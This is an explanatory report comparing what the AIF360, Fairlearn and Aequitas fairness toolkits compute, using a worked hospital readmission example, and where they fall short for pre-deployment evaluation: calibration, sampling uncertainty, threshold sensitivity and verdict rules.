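# Gaps in fairness toolkits (AIF360, Fairlearn, Aequitas) for evaluating predictive models before deployment

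## What fairness toolkits are and what evaluation before deployment has to settle

A fairness toolkit is a software package that compares how a predictive model treats different demographic groups. The model gives each person or case a score for an outcome that isn't yet known, such as whether a borrower will default or a patient will return to hospital. The user supplies the model's outputs, the outcomes that later occurred and a column recording race, sex or age. The toolkit computes rates for each group (the share of people the model selected, how often it was wrong) and the gaps between them. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), Aequitas and Fairlearn are three open-source fairness toolkits.

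An organisation deciding whether to release a model needs to know more than the size of those gaps. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of tests for medical models before release. It argues that the three toolkits measure gaps between subgroups but lack formal tests with pass marks and decision rules that allow for statistical uncertainty. Readers can check this claim against the toolkits' documentation, but they need to know some terms first.

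### A readmission model

A hospital might want to predict which diabetes patients will return within 30 days of going home. Fairlearn's *Diabetes 130-Hospitals Dataset* provides public data for this problem, covering 101,766 stays of one to fourteen days at 130 US hospitals and care networks over ten years. The features, or facts the model receives about each stay, include race, gender, age band, the admitting doctor's specialty, the primary diagnosis, two blood sugar results, changes in insulin dose, and whether the patient had been an inpatient or an emergency case in the year before. The label, or outcome the model learns to predict, is whether the patient returns within 30 days.

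On the day of discharge, the model turns the patient's features into a score S between 0 and 1. Patients who score at or above a threshold chosen by the hospital are flagged (Ŷ = 1) and get a place in a care-management programme. A month later, the hospital knows the outcome Y, which is 1 if the patient was readmitted and 0 if not. tidymodels' *Fair prediction of hospital readmission*, a tutorial for users of the statistical language R, starts from the same use of such scores.

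The budget often determines the threshold. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues note in *Aequitas* (2018) that public agencies can usually act on only a small number of cases, k, so they rank everyone by score and take the top k. The threshold is then the k-th person's score.

Suppose the programme has 270 places and the hospital tests the model on 1,500 past discharges, 1,000 from subgroup A and 500 from subgroup B. The confusion matrix sorts patients into four cells, according to whether the model flagged them and whether they returned, and counts the patients in each. The usual rates are fractions calculated from these counts.

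| | Subgroup A | Subgroup B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives, TP (flagged, returned) | 60 | 20 |
| False positives, FP (flagged, did not return) | 140 | 50 |
| False negatives, FN (no flag, returned) | 60 | 30 |
| True negatives, TN (no flag, did not return) | 740 | 400 |
| Selection rate: (TP + FP) / everyone | 20% | 14% |
| True positive rate: TP / (TP + FN) | 50% | 40% |
| False negative rate: FN / (TP + FN) | 50% | 60% |
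| False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN) | 15.9% | 11.1% |
| False discovery rate: FP / (TP + FP) | 70% | 71.4% |
| False omission rate: FN / (FN + TN) | 7.5% | 7.0% |

These rates depend heavily on their denominators. The same 140 unnecessary flags in subgroup A amount to 16% of the patients who stayed out of hospital and 70% of the patients the model flagged. Subgroup B has a worse false negative rate but a slightly better false omission rate, even though both rates count the same missed patients. Saleiro and colleagues argue that the purpose of the decision should determine which errors to watch: false positives where a flag can hurt someone, as with an inspection that ends in a fine, and false negatives where a flag brings help. A place in a care programme is help, so the patients with reason to complain are those who returned to hospital without being flagged.

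### AUC and calibration

All those rates depend on the threshold. The most common summary of a model's accuracy does not. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one:

AUC = P(Sᵢ > Sⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0), counting a tie as half.

In the invented test set, 170 patients returned and 1,330 did not, which gives 226,100 pairs of one patient who returned and one who did not. AUC is the share of these pairs that the model puts in the right order. Random ordering would give an AUC of about 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

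Halving the scores would ruin the model's calibration, though. A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every score s. For example, about 20% of the patients who score 0.2 come back. The model is calibrated within subgroups if the same holds for each subgroup a: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s. Saleiro and colleagues use a weaker version, which requires only that a given score carry the same risk in every subgroup. If a score of 0.2 meant a 30% risk in both A and B, the model would meet their version but not the stricter one, and a doctor who read the score as a probability would underestimate the risk in both subgroups.

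### Three parity conditions

Demographic parity requires the selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), to be the same for every subgroup a. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of Fairlearn's user guide, measures departures from it as the highest selection rate minus the lowest (here 20% − 14% = 6 percentage points) or the lowest divided by the highest (0.70). Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, call the difference "statistical parity difference", but Saleiro and colleagues, in the Aequitas paper, use "statistical or demographic parity" to mean that each group makes up an equal share of all the people selected. Subgroup B supplies one third of the patients, so equal selection rates would give it one third of the places, which satisfies Fairlearn's definition but violates the Aequitas paper's.

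Equal opportunity brings in the outcome. It requires that P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) be the same for every subgroup, so that patients who are going to return have the same chance of a flag whichever group they belong to. The gap in the example is 10 points. Equalized odds adds the matching condition for patients who will not return:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every a, for y = 1 and for y = 0.

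The false positive rates differ by 4.8 points, so the model fails on both counts. Bellamy and colleagues also define an "average odds difference", the mean of the two gaps, which is 7.4 points here. Because the gaps are signed, a gap of +10 points in one rate and −10 in the other would average to zero even though the model violates equalized odds.

Calibration compares outcomes among people with the same score, whereas equalized odds compares decisions among people with the same outcome. The two are therefore only loosely alike, although Saleiro and colleagues describe calibration as similar to equalized odds.

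None of these conditions specifies how large a gap is tolerable. Setting that limit requires a verdict rule, a stated rule that turns a number into a pass or a fail. Saleiro and colleagues accept any ratio between τ and 1/τ, and give τ = 0.8, the "80% rule", as an example. The ratio of 0.70 would fail it. The same cut-off is also called the four-fifths rule, and Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* warns that people very commonly misuse it.

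### Who built the toolkits and who looks after them

IBM Research released AIF360 in 2018. Bellamy and colleagues created it to get fairness algorithms out of research papers and into industrial use, and to give researchers a common framework for comparing them. They added an interactive website for business users. In September 2020 LF AI (2020), a foundation that supports open-source AI projects, took the toolkit over from IBM as an incubation project. Maintenance has since slowed, but the package is still downloaded often. The latest release listed in piwheels' *aif360* is version 0.6.1, from April 2024. In May 2026 depscope.dev, an index of software packages, still listed that version as current and dated the latest code change to November 2025. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, another index, recorded two code changes in a year, against 358 over the project's life, and more than 21,000 downloads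 in a single month.

The Center for Data Science and Public Policy at the University of Chicago released Aequitas in May 2018. Saleiro and colleagues built it for data scientists to audit their models while choosing between them, and for policymakers to run their own audits before accepting a model and periodically afterwards. They made a web application for policymakers that needs no programming. The Data Science for Social Good organisation (DSSG) now hosts the code. Its *aequitas* repository presents version 1.0.0, "Aequitas Flow", which extends the original audits with methods for mitigation, meaning changes to the data, the training or the decisions that shrink a gap. The repository lists no current maintainers.

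Fairlearn's *About Us* describes a more roundabout history. Miro Dudik of Microsoft Research started the project in 2018 as companion code to a paper on one mitigation algorithm. When he and his colleagues took the work to industry, they found that practitioners seldom needed that algorithm but very often needed a way to assess a model, so assessment became the package's main focus. Microsoft staff expanded it greatly in the second half of 2019, and the paper researchers usually cite for the toolkit appeared in 2020. Fairlearn has been a community project under neutral governance since 2021 and now has nine maintainers. It is the only one of the three toolkits with clear signs of regular releases. Piwheels' *fairlearn* dates version 0.13.0 to October 2025 and 0.14.0 to June 2026.

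### What the hospital has to find out

Before using the readmission model in patient care, the hospital has to answer seven questions, about subgroup parity, calibration, sampling uncertainty, threshold sensitivity, encoding stability, need alignment and latency. Bellibatlu and colleagues list most of these under other names. Their parity conditions cover subgroup parity, and they include calibration both overall and within each subgroup.

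Sampling uncertainty is how far a metric could differ on another test set of the same size from the same population. The 10-point gap in true positive rates is estimated from 120 returning patients in subgroup A and 50 in subgroup B, and the usual normal approximation gives a 95% interval from about −6 to +26 points. The data are therefore compatible with no gap and also with one more than twice as large. The uncertainty is a little greater with real hospital records, because each row is a stay rather than a person, and a patient with repeated stays counts several times.

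Threshold sensitivity is how much the decisions, or the gaps between subgroups, change when the threshold moves. If a budget cut shrinks the programme from 270 places to 150, the threshold rises and 120 patients lose their flags, though their health has not changed. They might come from A and B in proportion, or nearly all from B. The hospital cannot find out which from a table computed at one threshold. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe retuning as routine once a model is in use. An older edition of Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* addresses threshold sensitivity with a version of demographic parity for scores that requires equal selection rates at every possible threshold. Few models would satisfy it when the subgroups differ in actual risk.

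Encoding stability means that the decision stays the same when the same facts are recorded in a different form. Bellibatlu and colleagues list a diagnosis coded at a coarser level, a laboratory result in other units, and a flag for a second illness that comes from a slightly different database query as examples. The diabetes data sort HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, into percentage bands, with everything under 7% labelled normal and a top band above 8%. Many laboratories report HbA1c in millimoles per mole instead, and on that scale 6.5% is 48. A data pipeline that read 48 as a percentage would move a patient from the normal band to the highest, and the score might change.

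Need alignment concerns whether the scores follow the need that the decision is meant to serve. The hospital wants to help people who need care after discharge, but the label records who came back. A patient who was too ill or too poor to reach a hospital counts as "not readmitted", just like one who recovered. So a model could predict the label perfectly and still miss people in need. Every rate in the table above would look fine, because all of them are calculated as if the label were the truth. The current edition of Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* treats the general problem as one of construct validity, a social science term for how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure.

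Evaluation also has to cover inference latency, the time between sending a case to the model and receiving its output. A score that arrives after the patient has left the ward is too late for the discharge plan. The acceptable delay depends on the setting. An overnight batch job can take hours, but a doctor waiting at the screen needs the score much sooner.

### Three things called reliability

Writers on evaluation use "reliability" for at least three properties. Bellibatlu and colleagues mean stable output when equivalent inputs are encoded differently. In forecasting and machine learning, a "reliability diagram" plots observed frequencies against scores to show calibration. Elsewhere the word means repeatability, which is getting much the same figures after drawing a new test sample or retraining the model from a different random start.

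A model can have one of these properties without the others. One that gave every patient a score of 0.5 would be stable under re-encoding and across training runs, but badly calibrated for a population in which 11% return. From here on, "encoding stability" means the property Bellibatlu and colleagues describe, "calibration" means the property a reliability diagram shows, and "sampling uncertainty" means differences between test samples. "Reliability" with a capital R refers only to the RISED test.

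### What the law asks for

Three sets of rules require developers, or the organisations that use their models, to address parts of this list, but during 2026 lawmakers postponed one and regulators repealed another. In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to detect, prevent and correct biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness. Neither duty applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. In the meantime, the Omnibus lets providers process sensitive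 personal data to look for bias, under strict conditions. The American federal rule is the most relevant to the readmission model. Since January 2025 the health IT rule HTI-1 has required certified record software to show users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, including how the developer validated it and how well it performed, and has required developers to manage the tool's risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists readmission scores among the tools covered. A successor rule, HTI-5, finalised in October 2026, removes both requirements from 28 December, on the ground that clinicians rarely opened the information. Bellibatlu and colleagues still cite HTI-1 as a source of regulatory pressure, but that part of their case will soon be out of date. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable*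 (2026) calls the first of its kind in the country, remains in force. It requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the audit centres on selection rates and the ratios between them, the subject of the first of the hospital's seven questions. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects the city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law, to become more aggressive across its work.

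## What AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas compute, from their documentation

The three toolkits report different results from the same predictions. Suppose a model flags 30 of 100 patients in subgroup A and 21 of 100 in subgroup B. AIF360 and Fairlearn can report both the gap of 9 percentage points and the ratio of 0.70. Aequitas reports just the ratio but, unlike the other two, also labels the model unfair.

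### AIF360

AIF360's main class for auditing a model, ClassificationMetric, takes two copies of the test data, one with the true labels and one with the model's predictions. The user names a privileged and an unprivileged group by their attribute values, and a group can combine attributes, such as older women. The user must also specify which outcome is favourable, such as being flagged for help in a care programme or not being flagged in fraud detection.

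AIF360 computes the usual rates for each group and subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's. With B as the unprivileged group, the small example gives a statistical parity difference of 0.21 − 0.30 = −0.09. AIF360 also computes ratios, including "disparate impact", which is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70 here. If the user swaps the groups, the same predictions give +0.09 and 1.43. The sign of the difference shows which group the model favours. Each comparison has only two sides, so a hospital with five racial groups has to run several comparisons or pool some of the groups.

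AIF360 has three summary measures for equalized odds. In the readmission example, the average odds difference is −7.4 points. Gaps of opposite sign can cancel out in that average, so AIF360 also computes the average of the absolute gaps (7.4 points) and the "equalized odds difference", which is the larger of the two absolute gaps (10 points).

Those rates all need a threshold, but AIF360 also has "generalized" rates that use the scores directly. A returning patient with a score of 0.7 adds 0.7 to the generalized true positives and 0.3 to the generalized false negatives. The generalized true positive rate is the average score of the patients who returned, and the generalized false positive rate is the average score of those who did not. Users can roughly check calibration by adding a subgroup's generalized true and false positives and dividing by the size of the subgroup, which gives its average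 score. If that were 7% in subgroup B, where 10% of patients returned, the model would understate B's risk by 3 percentage points on average. The check is rough because high scores that are too high and low scores that are too low can cancel out.

The generalized entropy index measures inequality between individuals. It gives each person a "benefit" b, which is 1 for a correct prediction, 2 for a false positive and 0 for a false negative:

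E(α) = 1 / (nα(α − 1)) × Σᵢ [(bᵢ / μ)^α − 1], where bᵢ = ŷᵢ − yᵢ + 1 and μ is the average of b.

The parameter α, 2 by default, controls how much weight the index gives to different parts of the distribution. At α = 1 the formula takes a logarithmic form called the Theil index. The 1,500 readmission patients include 190 false positives and 90 false negatives, so μ is 1.067 and E(2) is about 0.080. AIF360 also has a between-group version, which replaces each person's benefit with the group's average. Here it is about 0.00016, or 0.2% of the total. Almost all the inequality is within subgroups, so closing the gap between A and B would hardly change the index.

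AIF360's "consistency" metric measures whether people with similar records get similar labels. It compares different people, unlike encoding stability, which concerns one person whose facts are recorded in two ways.

Several functions cover more than two named groups. Smoothed differential fairness compares all combinations of the protected attributes and reports the largest log ratio between any two of them in the chance of getting the same decision. Smoothing adds a small constant to each count. With a constant of 1, the rates in the small example become 31/102 and 22/102, and the log ratio is 0.34. Smoothing matters most in tiny subgroups. If the model flagged none of five patients, the raw rate would be zero and the log ratio infinite, but the smoothed rate is 1/7. A related metric, bias amplification, is the figure for the model's decisions minus the same figure for the original labels,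 so a positive value means that the model has widened a difference already in the data. The "rich subgroup" audit also covers groups defined by linear thresholds, such as everyone whose weighted sum of protected attributes exceeds some cut-off.

Subset scanning starts from a different question: in which group of patients do the scores disagree most with what happened? A user who already has a group in mind can get a bias score for it from AIF360's MDSSClassificationMetric. A separate function, AIF360's MDSS_bias_scan, searches the features for the highest-scoring subset, which might be patients over 70 with two earlier admissions. By default the score is a log-likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the outcomes fit if the true odds in subset S are q times the odds the model gave:

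score(S) = max over q of Σ [yᵢ ln q − ln(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ)], summed over the patients in S, where pᵢ is the model's score.

If 100 patients each have a score of 0.1 and 20 of them return, the best q is 2.25 and the bias score is 4.4. With 10 such patients and 2 returns, q is the same but the bias score is only 0.44, because it takes sample size into account. The scan tests calibration within subgroups, although AIF360 files it under bias detection. The bias score is not a p-value, and a search through thousands of subsets will find a fairly high one by chance. The default penalty of 10⁻¹⁷ does almost nothing to discourage complex subsets.

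AIF360 has a second interface, described in its *scikit-learn-Compatible API Reference*, that follows the conventions of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning. It doesn't yet cover everything in the original interface, but it is more flexible because users can supply any metric. The functions `difference` and `ratio` compare two groups on that metric, and `intersection` computes it for every combination of protected attributes.

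AIF360 is still at version 0.6.1, a small update to 0.6.0. The 0.6.0 release notes (AIF360, 2024) list new methods for rankings and a new distance measure based on optimal transport (the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another). The developers also removed the bias scan from the metrics modules, so code written for older versions has to import it from `aif360.detectors`. The notes also list a fix for a "logic error" in disparate impact and statistical parity difference, the package's two most basic metrics, so anyone comparing a new audit with an old one should rerun the old one.

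### Fairlearn

Fairlearn's central tool, MetricFrame, doesn't require a privileged group. The user supplies outcomes, predictions, one or more sensitive features and any number of metric functions. Fairlearn applies each function to the whole test set and to every subgroup, then summarises the subgroup values by their maximum, minimum, difference and ratio. By default, it compares the lowest value with the highest, so the small example gives a difference of 0.09 and a ratio of 0.70 regardless of the order of the groups. The user has to look at the subgroup table to see which group fares worse. Another setting compares each subgroup with the whole population.

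If the user passes two sensitive features, such as race and sex, MetricFrame reports every combination and leaves a blank where the test set contains nobody. Sensitive features can't be decimal numbers, so the user has to group a continuous measure into bands first. Control features also split the data, but Fairlearn reports a separate gap within each of their levels. A hospital group whose A and B patients tend to use different sites could make the site a control feature to see the gap at each one.

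A metric function only has to accept the outcomes and predictions as its first two arguments, and any further arguments must be columns with one entry per case, such as weights. Fairlearn leaves the meaning of the two main columns to the function, and the predictions can be probabilities. That makes a simple calibration check short to write:

```python
def calibration_gap(returned, score):
    return np.mean(score) - np.mean(returned)

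mf = MetricFrame(metrics=calibration_gap,
                 y_true=returned, y_pred=score,
                 sensitive_features=race,
                 n_boot=1000, ci_quantiles=[0.025, 0.975])
```

The subgroup table then shows how far the average score in each group lies above or below the observed rate. The table is a better guide to calibration than the summary difference. If the model overstates risk by 5 points in both groups, the difference is zero even though both groups are badly calibrated.

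The last two arguments enable the bootstrap, a way to estimate sampling uncertainty by resampling the test data. Fairlearn added it in *v0.10.0*, dated December 2023 on piwheels. MetricFrame draws rows at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new set of the original size. It does this `n_boot` times, recomputes every figure on each new set and reports the quantiles the user asked for. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* gives an example with 18 rows. Group *a* has 7 rows and a selection rate of 0.71. Across 100 resamples, the middle 68% of its selection rates run from 0.50 to 0.89, partly because the group's size also varies between about 5 and 9 rows.

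The maintainers warn that the test sample limits how accurate the intervals can be, and that more resamples make them more precise but not more accurate. They also warn that overlapping intervals don't show that two groups are equal. They recommend using the width of the intervals to judge whether to gather more data, and suggest that about 100 resamples can give reasonable estimates. But a 95% interval from 100 resamples depends on two or three values in each tail, so a user who wants a 95% interval should take many more.

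MetricFrame's intervals have two further problems. First, Fairlearn's difference can never be negative, so its interval can't cross zero. In the small example, the ordinary 95% interval for A's rate minus B's runs from about −0.03 to 0.21, which includes zero. Fairlearn's interval would start just above zero, which a reader could easily mistake for proof of a gap. Second, MetricFrame resamples single rows and has no argument for keeping one patient's stays together, so intervals from the diabetes data will tend to be too narrow.

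More recent changes to Fairlearn are small. The developers fixed the bootstrap for data with missing sensitive values in v0.12.0. The changes listed for v0.14.0, the current version, are maintenance, such as support for newer Python versions.

### Aequitas

Aequitas divides an audit into three steps, each with its own class. Its input is a table with a score, at least one attribute and a label, which is optional if the user only wants selection rates.

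The Group step builds a confusion matrix for each subgroup. The user can give Aequitas lists of thresholds as scores, percentages of the ranking or absolute ranks. This addresses part of the threshold question, because the hospital facing a cut from 270 places to 150 can enter both numbers as ranks and see which subgroup loses flags. But Group handles one attribute at a time, so a user who wants to audit black women separately must first create a column that combines race and sex.

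In the Bias step, Aequitas divides each subgroup's rates by those of a reference group. The reference can be the largest group, the group with the lowest value on each metric, or a group the user names. In the small example, the ratio is 0.70 with A as the reference. This step also runs significance tests at the 5% level. The API reference doesn't name the test, and by default the output shows True or False instead of p-values.

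The Fairness step turns the ratios into verdicts. As Aequitas' *Understanding Output* defines it, a subgroup passes on a metric if

1 − τ ≤ ratio ≤ 1 / (1 − τ).

At τ = 20%, the range is 0.8 to 1.25. The ratio of 0.70 falls below it, so Aequitas labels the selection rates unfair. Choosing B as the reference would give 1.43, which is also outside the range. An ordinary test of two proportions on the same data gives a p-value of about 0.14, so Aequitas can label a model "unfair" because of a difference that is not statistically significant. With 300 of 1,000 and 210 of 1,000, the p-value would be tiny but the label would be the same. Aequitas has both a pass mark and a significance test, so the RISED paper's claim that the toolkits lack formal tests is too broad. However, Aequitas has no rule that combines the two, for example by returning "inconclusive" when the sample is too small.

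The symbol τ is 20% in that formula but 0.8 in the 2018 paper on Aequitas, and the sample report in the documentation also shows "Fairness Threshold: 0.8". If the software expects 0.8 and a user enters 0.2, the accepted range becomes 0.2 to 5, and nearly any model will pass.

The readmission model shows how the verdicts work in practice. These are the six metrics in the sample report, with A as the reference group:

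| Metric | B's value / A's value | Verdict at τ = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all flags | 0.35 | Unfair |
| Selection rate | 0.70 | Unfair |
| False positive rate | 0.70 | Unfair |
| False negative rate | 1.20 | Fair |
| False discovery rate | 1.02 | Fair |
| False omission rate | 0.93 | Fair |

The model fails the false-positive check because subgroup B gets fewer unnecessary places in the programme. It passes the false-negative check, which matters most when flagged patients get help, even though it misses 60% of B's returning patients and 50% of A's.

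In Aequitas, one failing subgroup makes its whole attribute unfair, which makes the model unfair. The sample report in the documentation uses COMPAS, a public data set of risk scores for criminal defendants, with six racial groups, two sexes and three age bands. Without the three reference groups, that leaves eight subgroups, each tested on six metrics, and the model passes only if all 48 verdicts are "fair". One subgroup has 18 of the 7,214 people, so a single decision changes its selection rate by more than 5 percentage points. The plots can hide groups below a minimum size, and users can replace the τ rule through the Fairness class's `fair_eval` argument.

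The current version of Aequitas is 1.0.0, which Saleiro and colleagues released in January 2024. It added Flow, an experimental pipeline. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a way to compare methods of mitigation under the same conditions. The user picks one of eleven data sets or supplies a file. The software splits the data, trains models with each method, searches for good settings and audits the results. It then plots fairness against performance and marks the best trade-off. Flow draws confidence intervals when it compares methods, but these don't cover the figures for a single finished model.

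### Equal rates, unequal shares

"Share of all flags" in the table above is a plain description. Aequitas's own name for the metric is "predicted positive rate", and the name causes trouble. In the current project description, Saleiro and colleagues define two quantities, where PP is the number of people the model selects in a group g, |g| is the size of the group and K is the number selected in all groups together:

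- predicted prevalence = PP / |g|
- predicted positive rate = PP / K

The selection rate, which Aequitas calls predicted prevalence, is the share of a group that the model flags. Suppose the model flags 270 of 900 patients in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. The selection rate is 30% in both groups, so demographic parity holds exactly in AIF360 and Fairlearn. Aequitas also computes the predicted positive rate, which is each group's share of all flagged patients. This is 270/300 = 90% for A and 30/300 = 10% for B. The ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.11, which Aequitas marks as unfair.

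A small group can hardly pass this test. In the COMPAS sample report, the reference group has 3,696 members and the smallest group has 18. Even if the model selected all 18, it could select at most 22 of the 3,696 for the smallest group's share to reach 80% of the reference group's. The metric is appropriate when the aim is to give each group the same number of places, but it is the wrong one for a hospital that wants patients to have equal chances.

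In Aequitas, "statistical parity" compares groups' shares of everyone selected, whereas in AIF360 it compares their selection rates. Two teams could therefore audit the same model for statistical parity and correctly report opposite results. Until naming is consistent across the packages, an audit report should print the formula next to each figure.

### Where the 0.8 comes from

The 0.8 threshold in Aequitas comes from the four-fifths rule, used by the US agencies that enforced employment law. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, a 2024 law review article by Raghavan and Kim, traces the rule to the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four federal agencies wanted a practical way to decide which employers' tests to examine first. If one group's selection rate was below four-fifths of another's, the agencies would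 generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer would have to show that the test was valid.

The agencies described the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb, not a rule of law, and excluded its use for resolving individual complaints. Under their guidance, a smaller difference could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if the sample was small. In 1988 the Supreme Court noted that the rule had been no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. Courts have mostly preferred significance tests, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't automatically clear an employer.

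One of Raghavan and Kim's objections to using the ratio as a fairness metric is that it ignores sample size. A firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.67, and so does one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated bias against men. Significance tests help with this, but in a large enough sample even trivial differences are statistically significant.

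The ratio also depends on how selective the process is. Hiring 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of black applicants gives a ratio of 0.75, which fails, while hiring 90% and 73% gives 0.81, which passes even though the gap is 17 points and affects far more people. The readmission programme takes 18% of patients overall, so a given gap in percentage points gives a much worse ratio there than in a programme that takes nearly everyone.

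A third objection is that the ratio changes with the cut-off when two groups' scores have different distributions. A developer could choose a cut-off that passes even though the model's ranking still strongly favours one group. Developers could also influence the result by adding well-qualified members of the group that does badly to the test data, or by keeping the data set small so that no difference reaches significance. Even without such manipulation, a pass applies only to the data tested, so a model that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later.

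Perhaps the most serious objection to selection rates is that they don't measure whether the predictions are right. A model that flags people at random passes any test that only compares these rates. Raghavan and Kim point out that developers have outcome data before release that nobody will have afterwards, because an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. They want audits before deployment to use those data to check calibration and accuracy within subgroups.

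They do see a use for parity tests. Comparing selection rates doesn't use outcome labels, so biased labels can't distort the comparison, and it can serve as a check on outcome data that reflect past discrimination. Parity tests also give firms a reason to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, and such a model often exists. The objections are therefore strongest against the fixed cut-off and against relying on selection rates alone. For the hospital, a low ratio is a good reason to investigate, but the history of the 0.8 cut-off doesn't justify using it as the limit for a care programme, and especially not for false omission rates, to which Aequitas also applies it.

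Toolkits have helped to spread the confusion between the four-fifths rule and disparate impact. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise the field for building the rule into popular fairness software and leaving out the legal detail. AIF360 computes the ratio of selection rates without applying a pass/fail threshold, but it labels the ratio "disparate impact", the name of a legal claim for which the ratio is only the first piece of evidence.

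### Mitigation

All three packages also include methods for reducing a gap by changing the training data (pre-processing), the training procedure (in-processing) or the model's scores and decisions (post-processing). AIF360's methods include reweighting the training cases, training against an adversary and adjusting predictions afterwards. Fairlearn has pre-processing and post-processing methods, adversarial training and "reductions", which train a model under a fairness constraint. Aequitas Flow supports 15 methods, including separate thresholds for each group and FairGBM, a constrained form of boosted decision trees. The toolkits overlap because developers have reused one another's work. AIF360 (2021) added two of Fairlearn's reduction algorithms, and Aequitas Flow offers the same two.

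### Ready-made, pluggable and absent

The table below classifies each feature by how much work it leaves to the user. "Ready-made" means a documented function provides the feature, at least in part. "Pluggable" means the user can write a short function that the toolkit applies to each subgroup. "Absent" means the user has to do the main work outside the toolkit.

| What the hospital has to find out | AIF360 | Fairlearn | Aequitas |
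|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup parity | Ready-made | Ready-made | Ready-made, one attribute at a time |
| Calibration | Subset scan ready-made; other checks pluggable | Pluggable | Absent |
| Sampling uncertainty | Absent | Ready-made (bootstrap intervals) | Ready-made (significance tests) |
| Threshold sensitivity | Pluggable | Pluggable | Ready-made (lists of thresholds) |
| Encoding stability | Absent | Absent | Absent |
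| Need alignment | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Inference latency | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Verdict rule | Absent | Absent | Ready-made (τ rule) |

Fairlearn users can easily test threshold sensitivity by passing scores as the predictions, along with a dictionary of functions that each compute the selection rate at a different cut-off. A single MetricFrame then reports the results for all the cut-offs, with a bootstrap interval for each. Aequitas's lists need less code but don't include intervals.

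The entries for encoding stability need some qualification. None of the packages can change the units of a blood test in a patient's record and rerun the model, but a user who has done that can summarise the results with a toolkit. MetricFrame doesn't require its first column to hold true outcomes, so the hospital could enter the original decisions there and the decisions on the re-encoded records in the other column. The error rate for each subgroup would then be the share of its decisions that changed.

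Need alignment has a similar workaround. If the hospital has a second measure of need, such as emergency visits or a nurse's assessment, it can repeat the audit with that measure as the label and see whether the gaps change. Finding a better measure is the hard part, and software can't do it. Latency has no such workaround, because an audit starts from finished predictions, after the delay has already happened.

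## Published comparisons of coverage, checked against the tools

Developers who release a new fairness tool often publish a coverage table, which marks the features that each of several tools has. A good table could save the hospital weeks of reading, but the developers choose which features to list, and they tend to choose ones that their own tool has. Almost every published comparison that includes AIF360, Fairlearn or Aequitas comes from the developers of another tool.

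The main exception is Lee and Singh's 2021 review of six open-source toolkits, including AIF360 and Google's What-If Tool. Lee and Singh had no toolkit to promote, and they used a focus group, interviews and a survey to compare the toolkits with what practitioners said they needed. In a set of slides with the same title as the review, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Thirunahari lists two gaps in features: the toolkits covered only part of the model pipeline and gave little information about possible mitigation.

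Later papers cite this review for different conclusions. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors include Lee and Singh, reports that the review rated AIF360 and Fairlearn among the most useful and best documented toolkits. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the review found AIF360 the least user-friendly. Both can be true, since a well-documented package can still be hard to use, but either paper alone gives a one-sided impression of AIF360.

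### What the tables count

Jesus and colleagues compare AIF360, Fairlearn, the original Aequitas and Aequitas Flow on eleven functions, in a table that they say highlights "key gaps we aimed to fill". Aequitas Flow lacks only regression, which predicts a quantity instead of a yes-or-no outcome. Fairlearn lacks three functions, AIF360 four and the original Aequitas seven.

Seven of the eleven rows cover ways to build or choose a fairer model, such as mitigation during training or automatic tuning of settings. Only the row for group fairness metrics matches one of the hospital's seven questions. A package could have all eleven functions and still not measure calibration, encoding stability or latency.

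Delaney and colleagues compare AIF360 and Fairlearn with their own toolkit, OxonFair, which reduces gaps between groups by setting a separate threshold for each. Most of their nine criteria concern how flexibly a toolkit can enforce fairness and whether it handles images and text as well as tables. They mark AIF360 as unable to support three or more groups. This is correct for the mitigation methods they discuss, which choose a threshold per group. But AIF360 can measure gaps across more than two groups, using either its smoothed differential fairness metric or its `intersection` function.

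In *MMM-fair*, Swati, Roy and colleagues (2025) compare eight tools, including their own, on ten features. Two of the features, a chat interface and explanations written by a language model, could help a manager follow an audit, but they don't add any measurements to it.

The number of functions in a toolkit isn't a good guide to its coverage either. According to *The Right Tool for the Job* (2022), a survey of open-source auditing tools, AIF360 contains more than 70 fairness metrics and 10 mitigation algorithms. None of those metrics measures how long a prediction takes or tests a model on the same patient record in two different units.

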